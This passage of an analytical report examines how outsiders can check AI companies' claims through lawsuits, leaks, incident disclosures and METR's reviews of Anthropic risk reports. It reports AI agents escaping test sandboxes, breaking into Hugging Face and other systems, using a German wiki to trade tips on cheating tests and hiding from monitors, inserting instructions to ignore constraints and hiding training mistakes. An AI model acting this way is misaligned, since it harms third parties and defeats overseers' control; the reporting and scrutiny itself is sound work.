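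Natasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director who voted to remove Altman in November 2023, testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". The Mendocino Voice (2026), which reports her testimony, also reports that of Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). Campbell said the company had dissolved her team and offered its members other jobs, and that she had seen the company become more focused on products.

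Counting these witnesses could overstate the evidence, because their accounts may not be independent. In the public *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever, a co-founder who also voted to remove Altman, discusses a long memo he wrote for the directors about Altman's conduct. He testified that most of its screenshots came from Murati, and that he had not checked some of her accounts with the people they concerned. Where McCauley or another director relied on that memo, their testimony and Murati's come from one source.

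### OpenAI's answer

Altman denied trying to deceive the board and called what had happened misunderstandings. He disagreed with Sutskever's statement that Altman had shown a pattern of lying. Murati's testimony helped him somewhat, since she described her criticism of him as "completely management related".

Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who sits on OpenAI's board, testified that it had not been his experience that the company put profit before safety. He said about 200 people worked on safety there, in several teams. KTVU's log doesn't show how he arrived at that figure, but critics who point to the closure of particular safety teams usually have no such total. A company can close teams that study long-term risks while employing more people to build safeguards for its products, so Campbell and Kolter may both be right. Kolter joined the board in August 2024, after the events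 Murati described, so he could not speak to those from experience.

Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that OpenAI also argued Musk was using the lawsuit to undermine a competitor. Musk owns a rival company, xAI, which is a good reason to look hard at what his lawyers chose to present but has little bearing on whether Murati remembered a conversation correctly. She also had an interest, because she now runs a competing AI company. So did witnesses on OpenAI's side. Josh Achiam, its chief futurist, testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" in 2018 for questioning the safety of racing to build advanced AI, and then acknowledged a stake in OpenAI worth more than $50 million.

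David Schizer's testimony on OpenAI's governance is especially easy to misread. Musk's side paid Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, $1,500 an hour. Musk's lawyer asked him to suppose that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was required. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was applying nonprofit practice to the lawyer's assumptions, which he had not investigated. If GPT-4 Turbo was the model that Murati sent to the safety board, one of those assumptions was false.

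### Evidence the jury did not hear

The judge excluded evidence that helped each side. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), she kept out a Wall Street Journal article about Altman's removal and a former OpenAI executive's posts about why he had left. Both were hearsay, meaning statements made outside court and offered as proof of what they assert. Courts restrict hearsay because the source can't be cross-examined. She also barred OpenAI from telling jurors that a prominent law firm had investigated Altman's dismissal, and from presenting the decisions of the California and Delaware attorneys general, who had not objected to its restructuring.

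The court excluded this material without finding it false. An outsider studying OpenAI's safety culture can still read the executive's posts and weigh them, so a trial record may contain less evidence than is already public.

The judge also let Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testify about the risks of AI and the incentives to pursue it despite those risks. She noted that he had offered no opinion on OpenAI's specific safety practices. Although AI safety came up a good deal at the trial, the main expert on the subject was not there to assess OpenAI's tests or safeguards.

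### Why the verdict did not settle the safety claims

On 18 May, nine jurors decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. The law gave him three years to sue over his claim that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, and less time for his claim that its leaders had enriched themselves unjustly. OpenAI argued that the time limit had started years earlier, noting that it had set up its for-profit company in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023.

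The judge had twice refused to end the case over this dispute because it depended on contested facts about dates and knowledge. Once the jurors decided the dispute against Musk, they did not need to consider his allegations that OpenAI had abandoned its mission, and the Daily Journal reported that they never did.

The verdict is no evidence about Murati's testimony, because Musk sued too late whether or not Altman misled her in 2023. OpenAI cannot fairly cite the verdict as clearing its safety record. Its critics also cannot dismiss it as a technicality that hid a finding in their favour, because there was no such finding.

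Even a full victory for Musk would have left the question open, because the jury could have found that the defendants breached a charitable trust or enriched themselves unjustly without deciding what Altman said about the safety board. The evidence was also more testimony than documents. After two weeks of testimony, Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no "smoking-gun" document had emerged, and the judge remarked that the trial came down to whom the jurors would believe.

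The jury was only advisory, so the judge could have decided differently. She adopted its verdict as her own and told the lawyers that substantial evidence supported it, Fortune (2026) reported. Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) quotes a law professor who says such a verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, which would review the judge's decision. Musk said he would appeal. If he won on the time limit, a court might have to consider the rest of the case.

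### The ChatGPT tracker suits

Two people sued OpenAI in May 2026 over the Meta and Google trackers on ChatGPT's website. Saje Lim filed first, in northern California on 5 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026). She dropped the case eight days later, before any judge ruled on it, and did so without prejudice, which leaves her free to sue again (docket traced by p4sc4l, 2026). On the same day, Amargo Couture filed a similar suit in southern California, which continued.

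Couture alleges that she asked ChatGPT about her health and finances and used the same browser for her Facebook and Google accounts. MediaPost's *OpenAI Sued For Allegedly Disclosing Queries To Meta, Google* (2026) reports that her complaint accuses ChatGPT of disclosing users' queries to Meta and Google in real time. PPC Land (2026) summarises the data more narrowly as conversation topics, email addresses and persistent identifiers. The narrower version fits the recorded traffic better, because researchers found mainly chat titles, addresses and identifying data leaving ChatGPT's pages, not whole prompts. A court may treat a chat title differently from the message itself.

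By mid-July OpenAI had asked the judge to dismiss the case, and in August it filed further papers supporting the request. It argued that Couture had consented, because its terms and privacy policy "expressly inform users" that information about their use of ChatGPT, including their prompts, may go to third parties (MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026)). This argument is not an admission that prompts went to Meta, because OpenAI's lawyers could accept the allegation for the sake of argument and say that it would not matter.

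The argument is still useful to outsiders because it is a formal statement of how OpenAI reads its own policy, and anyone can now compare that reading with the text. Shopifreaks (2026) reports that OpenAI relied on language about vendors and service providers. The parties dispute whether an ordinary user would take that language to include an advertising company. The date of the wording also matters, because OpenAI added a notice about third-party trackers on 15 August 2026, and Couture could not have read it before typing her questions in 2025.

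An August ruling against xAI shows how a court may treat consent. A Grok user had sued xAI over privacy, and the company tried to move the case to Texas under a clause in its terms. The judge refused, finding that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of those terms (Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*). ChatGPT's screens are different and so was the clause, so the result does not automatically apply to Couture. Outsiders can save dated screenshots of sign-up pages, which a court may need as evidence.

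OpenAI asked for a hearing on 5 October. If the judge accepts the consent argument, the case could end without anyone establishing what the trackers sent. If she rejects it, Couture's lawyers get discovery and could ask for OpenAI's tracker settings and its contracts with Meta and Google. Those would help answer questions that a recording of the browser's traffic doesn't, such as why OpenAI installed the trackers and what Meta and Google were allowed to do with the data.

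### The contractor suits and the Gemini suit

The suits over human reviewers started from a leak. On 14 September 2026, Cox (2026) reported in 404 Media's *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contained sensitive personal information. He relied on leaked internal documents and real prompts. Days later, two users filed a proposed class action (a suit on behalf of everyone in the same position) alleging that OpenAI had misled them, because "strangers" at outside companies reviewed millions of chats without consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

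A complaint that follows a news story this closely may rest on the same documents, so it adds little weight to the story. There is little dispute that contractors read ChatGPT conversations. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), the reviewers see anonymised conversations, and OpenAI acknowledges that some sensitive information may remain visible. The suits depend on what users had been told, and outsiders can start to check that using archived copies of the policies and settings pages. At the complaint stage, the figure of "millions" is the plaintiffs' allegation.

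Google users sued the company, accusing it of using its Gemini assistant to track private communications in its email, chat and videoconferencing services. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed the suit in July 2026 because the users had not been specific enough about what data Google accessed or what future harm they might suffer. The judge gave them permission to amend it.

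The dismissal does not establish that Gemini never accessed the users' messages. It does show why claims about data a company already holds are hard to support. Google stores its users' email, so if Gemini read a message on Google's servers, nothing unusual would pass through the user's browser. The users need details to get discovery, but many of those details are in records they can get only through discovery. Couture had an easier start because anyone with the right software could have watched ChatGPT's page contact Meta.

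### How a suit can change a promise

A lawsuit can also change a company's practice before the case ends. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted ChatGPT's output logs as possible evidence that the chatbot reproduces its articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve, until further notice, all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

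For several months, a court order kept OpenAI from following its usual 30-day deletion schedule for ordinary consumer accounts. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, its business product. When consumers deleted a chat in June 2025, it disappeared from their history, but OpenAI kept a copy on its servers. The duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September, after the parties agreed to lift it.

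OpenAI technically kept its retention promise, because the promise had an exception for legal obligations. Exceptions like this are easy to overlook on a help page, and this one applied to millions of people at once. An outsider could not have detected the change in retention by testing the product. It became known because the court's order was in an open file and OpenAI publicly objected to it.

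The dispute also provided some evidence for the original claim. OpenAI fought the order, arguing in part that keeping the logs would override its users' choices and require engineering work. A company that had secretly been keeping everything would have had fewer grounds to object. This is only moderate support, because a company might also resist to protect its reputation or to keep evidence from its opponent. But OpenAI made these statements to a judge who could have punished false ones, which makes them stronger evidence than a help page.

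### A suit that ended with evidence nobody else has seen

The suit against LinkedIn, by contrast, supported the company. In September 2024 LinkedIn updated its privacy policy to cover training AI on members' data, after adding a setting that let them refuse. In January 2025 a paying member sued in California, alleging that LinkedIn had shared customers' private messages with other companies for AI training. The complaint relied on the timing and wording of those changes, which looked to the plaintiff like an attempted cover-up.

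LinkedIn denied using private messages for training, and the plaintiff withdrew the suit nine days after filing. His lawyers said the company had shown them evidence supporting its denial.

The withdrawal of the suit is fairly good evidence for LinkedIn's claim. The opposing lawyers had a financial reason to keep the case going, and admitting that a suit was mistaken reflects poorly on them. They also had some ability to judge the evidence LinkedIn showed them privately. However, LinkedIn never filed that evidence in court, so nobody else can tell whether it covered all the relevant systems and dates. The lawyers withdrew the suit without prejudice, and no judge made any finding. The record therefore supports the statement that opposing lawyers dropped the accusation after seeing private evidence, but not that a court cleared LinkedIn.

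It also shows that a suspicious policy change proves little about conduct. A company may rewrite its policy because it has started a new practice or because its lawyers noticed that the old text was unclear, and the change may look the same either way. By contrast, Lim's lawsuit over ChatGPT was withdrawn after eight days without a comparable explanation, so the withdrawal is not evidence for or against OpenAI.

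### What the selection leaves out

Lawyers choose exhibits that help them win. If discovery produces 200,000 messages from an honest executive and one in a thousand sounds bad when read alone, the other side has 200 damaging exhibits to choose from. A striking message is much more convincing if it describes a specific act that someone else can confirm, or if the reply shows that the recipient understood it the same way. The full exhibit is often only a few pages long, so readers can quickly check the context of a line quoted in the press.

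When one side presents only part of the evidence, the other can correct some of the gaps by filing the rest of a conversation or calling another witness. If it could easily have done so and didn't, that is some evidence that the rest would not have helped. The inference is weaker when the point was not central to the case. In Musk's trial, each side had 24 hours to present its case, and OpenAI could defeat the claims entirely by showing that Musk had sued too late. Its lawyers might reasonably have spent little time on an old dispute over the safety board, even if they had a good answer to Murati's testimony.

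Attacks on a witness's character are a particularly poor guide to safety. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers questioned Altman's honesty by citing former colleagues and criticism from earlier in his career. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, reports that Murati answered "Not always" when asked whether she had found Altman candid by autumn 2023. Such evidence is a reason to want confirmation of what Altman says about OpenAI's safety work, but it doesn't show which of his statements are false.

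A settlement usually limits how much evidence becomes public. The parties usually agree that the defendant admits nothing, and a protective order may require the lawyers to return or destroy the material they received. A payment is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because a company with a 5% chance of losing $400 million would save money on average by settling for anything under $20 million, even before counting legal fees. The other terms can be more informative. If a company agrees to delete certain data or hire an outside assessor, outsiders have a new and often more exact promise to check. The public can normally read the terms of a class action settlement because a judge has to approve them.

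Court records also describe past practices, which may have changed by the time a case is decided. Musk sued in 2024, and by the trial in 2026 the safety episodes that witnesses described were at least two years old. OpenAI had since rewritten its safety framework and replaced most of the board that removed Altman. The tracker suit has the same limitation, because researchers who checked ChatGPT again in 2026 found that the trackers collecting conversation data were gone. Couture could still win over what happened to her questions in 2025, but current users would learn little from that about where their questions go now.

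## Incidents, leaks and records held by other parties

A lawsuit can take years to make a company's records public. An accident can expose conduct inside a company within days, because it may leave evidence on other people's computers. Employees can also talk to reporters without waiting for a court order.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was an accident of this kind. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and got into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July, describes an autonomous system whose actions produced a log of more than 17,000 events. When the disclosure was posted, OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible.

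An outsider could not have discovered this by questioning OpenAI's models or comparing its documents. Hugging Face had its own logs, which OpenAI could not edit. If OpenAI had announced that its tests stayed contained that month, those logs would have been evidence against that claim.

A victim's records show what an intruder did, but not necessarily who sent it. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it did not know which model had powered the attack. It suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without any. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that his company had suspected a frontier lab, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. Hugging Face had not mentioned this suspicion in its 16 July post.

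The two companies identified the attacker by comparing records. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. This account comes from OpenAI, but Hugging Face could easily contradict it if it were wrong, and would have had reason to.

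### Who disclosed what, and when

OpenAI admitted its part in a short announcement on 21 July and published a technical report on 26 August. In between, Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported part of the story, citing unnamed people. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) confirmed that the agents had also broken into the assets of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company. CyberScoop covered state officials' response.

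| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a file, the first entry on an unauthorised message board | OpenAI, in August |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI, 26 August |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop | OpenAI, 26 August |
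| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of a shared internal service, repairs it and resumes testing | OpenAI, 26 August |
| 8–9 July | Agents get out of their test environment and onto the internet | Reuters' unnamed sources in July ("around July 9"), then OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf, to Reuters |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack and says it has told law enforcement | Hugging Face |
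| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected | OpenAI, 26 August |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network starts an investigation, and the companies match their records | OpenAI, 26 August |
| 28 July | Modal Labs says that agents also broke into a customer's assets | Modal Labs, to Reuters and Axios |
| August | Fifteen state attorneys general ask OpenAI for details, and Alabama's issues a subpoena | State officials, reported by CyberScoop |

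The account of events before 8 July comes entirely from OpenAI, and nobody outside the company has fully checked it. OpenAI invited the evaluation group METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour, but METR (2026) says they looked mostly at 7 to 13 July. The earlier incidents and OpenAI's own investigation were outside their scope. Still, the entry for 27 June is credible because it embarrasses OpenAI, whose staff saw the warning and let the test continue. OpenAI is unlikely to have invented this, though it may have left out something worse.

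Hugging Face's later report is easier for other security experts to assess than OpenAI's. It contains code and evidence from the company's systems, while OpenAI's longer report is almost entirely prose (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI also left out the instructions it had given the agents, which an outsider would need to judge how far they had strayed from their task.

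State officials have so far demanded information but added few new facts, and their accounts are not always reliable. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but the models escaped from an internal test, and OpenAI says it never intended to release the one that drove the attack.

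### What OpenAI had said about supervision

In March 2026, OpenAI published an article on how it monitored its internal coding agents for misalignment. In August, it acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes down as it works, "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, compares this admission with the company's earlier statements on monitoring.

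The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because the March article, judging by its title, was about coding agents, and a hacking test is a different use of a model. But the incident showed that OpenAI watched a hacking test less closely than everyday programming, when a reader could reasonably have expected it to watch the test at least as closely.

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July also made its tests sound more isolated than its August report supports. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that the tests ran in "a highly isolated environment". According to the August report, agents in training had reached the internet by 26 May, through the same internal service that the July agents exploited.

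After describing the attack on Hugging Face's servers, the announcement said that OpenAI's security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The alert on 19 July was about activity in OpenAI's own network, and the company saw no link with Hugging Face at first. By then Hugging Face had stopped the attack and published its account. The quoted sentence is defensible if "this" means the activity inside OpenAI, but most readers would take it to mean the attack.

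OpenAI argues that the incident reveals little about its products, because it had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. It later tested this and reported that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. This defence is relevant, but it relies on OpenAI's own measurement. The incident is strong evidence about how OpenAI supervised its internal tests, but much weaker evidence about ChatGPT.

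### Testing a leak against later evidence

Reuters' report in July relied mainly on people who spoke without permission, who may repeat rumours or have grievances. Reporters therefore look for a second person with direct knowledge of the same fact, and ask the company to comment before publishing. Two employees who heard something in the same meeting count as little more than one source. Articles that give the number of sources for each claim, as this one did, help readers judge which parts to trust more.

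OpenAI's spokeswoman told Reuters that the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not reply when asked to describe them. A month later OpenAI published enough detail to test the main claims.

| What Reuters reported in July | Sources | What OpenAI disclosed in August |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tried to break out around 9 July | Two unnamed people | Agents reached the internet on 8 July and gained further control on 9 July |
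| OpenAI realised that its agent was responsible only after 16 July | Two unnamed people | It made the connection on 20 July |
| Staff spotted clues in the logs on 18–19 July | Two unnamed people | An alert on 19 July started the investigation |
| The companies first communicated about the hack on or around 20 July | Wolf and three unnamed people | OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face about it on 17 July, as a customer |
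| Before the attack, an agent had left notes on escaping OpenAI's controls | Three unnamed people | Agents had shared methods of reaching the internet since May |

The Reuters report is mostly accurate. Its one clear error is the date of first contact, which is wrong only if asking about one's own data counts as communicating about the hack. Reuters also understated the problem. It reported that at least a week had passed between the first signs of trouble and OpenAI's discovery, although OpenAI staff had seen signs in late May. The claim that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests is much less certain, because Reuters heard it from only one person. Reuters said it could not establish whether the disconnection was related to the attack.

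Leaked documents need different checks. A reporter can compare names, dates and formatting with documents known to be genuine, ask another employee whether they have seen the text, and ask the company about exact passages. The company's reply may show whether the document is real. OpenAI, for instance, hardly disputes the practice described in 404 Media's leaked files on ChatGPT's human reviewers.

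An authentic leaked document may still be a draft or a rule that staff ignore. If a leaked policy allows a chatbot to do something harmful, outsiders can query the chatbot to see whether it does. The leaker also chooses which documents to send, so the selection may favor the leaker's case.

Former employees sometimes speak openly. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, who had worked there on what would happen when models could cheat their way through the systems they run on. Herbert-Voss said this problem was very hard to defend against and was one reason for leaving the company. This is good evidence that somebody at OpenAI foresaw the danger, but it doesn't show that the managers who approved the July test knew of the warning.

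### Incidents that surfaced late

Hugging Face was unusually well prepared, with security staff and automated tools that search its logs. Other victims may have the records but not know what they mean.

For about two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki that anyone can edit, to trade tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. Its moderator noticed spam on 2 June and spent at least a few minutes every evening for six weeks deleting pages one at a time, Business Today (2026) reported. Nobody outside OpenAI publicly identified the source until the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, investigated in August. They worked only from what the agents had written on the wiki, according to Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*.

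The researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, which is weak evidence of its involvement because anybody can register such a name. The activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site from visitors linked to OpenAI addresses, which is better evidence that the company found out and intervened. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters published it, and did not say when it learned of it.

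Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, but that denial does not cover executives who are not lawyers.

An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September, Information Age reported in November. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI may not have known of the breach in June, so the delay alone does not show that the company concealed it. If OpenAI did not know, its monitoring had missed an intrusion into a government system. To tell which happened, an investigator would need to know when OpenAI first identified the breach.

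### Whether outsiders can check OpenAI's incident reports

On 16 September OpenAI published six cases of misbehaviour by its models and a procedure for reporting more. By 16 October it had published 19, most of them from May or June, according to a Fortune article that month. No US law required this, and California's SB 53 does not cover most such cases.

Any OpenAI employee can now flag a suspected safety incident. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* that OpenAI promises to publish an incident within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI meets these deadlines only if it also publishes the date an employee flagged each incident.

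OpenAI wrote that decisions about the future of AI development should rest on evidence that outsiders can inspect. Its first six reports only partly meet that standard. In three of them, the models' actions left no obvious trace outside OpenAI, so outsiders have to rely on its account of what happened. One model inserted instructions to ignore its constraints into summaries of its own work, another hid mistakes during training, and a group of models passed answers through an internal service.

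In the other three, models used an access key that somebody had accidentally exposed online, or uploaded files to public hosting services. The owner of the key and the hosting companies may still have records. An outsider would need to know whom to ask, and the hosts may already have deleted the files.

Confirming a published case would also reveal nothing about the cases OpenAI did not publish. Constantin (2026), in *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, notes that all six involved unreleased models or training runs. They are therefore poor evidence about the products people use. OpenAI also expects complex cases involving third parties to take longer, so its list will probably be missing some of the cases that harmed outsiders.

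Another gap comes from detection, since OpenAI told Axios that it had previously lacked sufficient controls to catch such incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, it used improved monitoring tools to review records of millions of past training and test runs. The cluster of cases in May and June could mean that models misbehaved more in those months, or that OpenAI searched the records from those months more thoroughly.

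### What a count of incidents measures

A company can publish only the incidents it notices, and it may not publish all of those. If *N* is the true number of incidents, *q* the share that the company notices and *r* the share of those that it publishes, then

published incidents = *N* × *q* × *r*.

Suppose a careful company has 50 incidents in a year, notices 60% of them and publishes 80% of those, so it reports 24. A careless competitor has 200, notices 10% and publishes 20% of those, so it reports 4. Ranking the two by published incidents would make the careless company look six times safer, although it had four times as many incidents.

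Trends in reported incidents are also hard to interpret. If a company halves its incidents and doubles the share it notices, the published number stays the same. A sudden rise may follow better monitoring, which is one reason a company that reports more incidents may be safer. It may also be less safe, because having more incidents raises the count too.

Independent searches can help separate these explanations. Suppose that a company has published 20 incidents, and outsiders who did not use its list find 10, of which 4 are on it. The company has apparently published about 40% of its incidents, which suggests a total of around 50. The general formula, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations, is

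*N* ≈ (company's list × outsiders' list) / number on both.

This works only if the two searches are independent and cover the same kind of incident. Large, long-running incidents are easier for everyone to find, so they tend to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate of the total too low. Outsiders also can't find incidents that stayed on a company's internal systems, so the estimate would cover only those that left public traces. A case that the company confirmed after outsiders exposed it should not count as being on the company's own list.

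Nobody has enough data to do this for OpenAI, but the wiki suggests that public traces had gone unnoticed. Fortune (2026) reported that outsiders had found 12 more affected websites within days of the researchers' report. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who kept finding more. The agents had probably visited some of these sites before that week, and more people were now looking.

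It is also unclear what counts as one incident. The 13 websites could count as 13 incidents or one. METR and Redwood counted about 1,200 agents on the message board that preceded the Hugging Face attack. About 700 of them joined in, but most people would call the attack one incident.

Databases can make this worse. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents, which uses AI to write its summaries, has at least three entries covering the wiki. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start to May 2023, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the takeover to spring 2024. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines the takeover with the attack on Hugging Face. A researcher who counted entries by year would find OpenAI agents hijacking a wiki in 2023 and 2024, though they did so in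 neither year.

Who disclosed an incident first and how long disclosure took may be more informative than the number of incidents. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI did, and outside researchers exposed the wiki. The earliest of OpenAI's first six reported cases dated from the previous October and became public about eleven months later. OpenAI's record was poor by these measures until September 2026, and the new procedure should improve it if the company meets its own deadlines.

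Companies that have disclosed nothing are harder to judge. When KQED covered the Hugging Face attack in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly acknowledged that models had escaped containment. KQED warned that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others did not mean they had had no such incidents. By late August, Meta had acknowledged that one of its models had hacked a real-world system during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

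## What inside access reveals that public evidence does not

Outsiders can estimate how much they are missing from cases where someone saw both the public and private records. Anthropic's count of its own incidents is a small example. On 30 July 2026, the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems three times during cybersecurity tests. Staff had found these incidents by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, they found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

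For about six weeks, anyone relying on public evidence would have counted three incidents when there were at least four. Anthropic had not concealed the fourth, because it didn't know about it until August. METR had not found it either. Preparing records for an outside reader was enough to uncover it.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then examined more closely. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is decent evidence against a fifth incident of the same type, but weaker evidence about misbehaviour that needs no internet connection, because the first scan did not search for it.

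### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic makes a three-layer argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It considers them unlikely to be able to do serious harm unnoticed, and very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that runs through all their behaviour. It expects monitoring and other safeguards to stop most of the harm from milder misalignment. The public version of the report is redacted.

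Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR from the company's internal version in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, the first layer of the argument, and put much less weight on the other layers, such as Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

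The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if one existed. The internal version also contained examples, withheld from the public, that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A scorecard based on published documents could not have taken those examples into account.

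Examples of what a monitor missed can change a reader's view of monitoring in a way that a summary can't. If a company reports that its monitor caught 90 of 100 harmful actions, the figure is the same whether the ten misses were trivial or included a model disabling its own logging. Readers of the review know that the public evidence was too favourable, but they can't judge by how much without the examples.

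METR also described the review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report, so the reviewers could not compare that report with Anthropic's logs. This matters more for the finding that the models' capabilities were limited than for the finding on monitoring. The capabilities finding partly relies on Anthropic having tested the models well, whereas a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses in an internal document.

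Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply. It could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after the company's comments but kept its conclusions.

A veto can still mislead people who read many reviews. Suppose evaluators write 50 reviews, 10 of them unfavourable, and companies block 5 of those. Readers would see 5 unfavourable reviews out of 45, or 11%, instead of 20%. The October review is trustworthy on this point because it appeared uncut, but outsiders can't count the reviews that are never published.

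### Sound conclusions on weak evidence

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since the first one, which it covered in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The later reviews help show where public evidence is most misleading.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. METR found the evidence generally clearly represented. The main disagreement was over the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, or how likely it was to detect a misaligned model. This is *d*, the power of a test, and a reader who sees only that a model passed cannot work it out.

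In May METR (2026) reviewed a different claim, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research and development in any field. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one question as a "no". Someone reading only the summary would probably have missed the mistake.

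METR wrote that it would likely have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Inside access therefore showed that the report's argument was weak, but much of the support for the conclusion came from outside the company.

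In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In all three reviews since May, METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed part of Anthropic's case. One explanation is that the low-risk conclusions depend heavily on what models can't yet do, which outsiders can partly test on released models. As models become more capable, companies will have to rely more on alignment and monitoring, which are much harder to test from outside.

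The private record does not always differ so much from the public one. Early in 2026, METR assessed the risk of AI agents operating without authorisation inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no company redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. That is reassuring about what METR saw, but it can't cover what the companies did not show it.

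### More access can mean less publication

METR (2026) drafted a summary of its evaluation for the system card of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. METR had far more information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the November review.

| METR's work in 2026 | What it saw | Anthropic's power over the text |
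|---|---|---|
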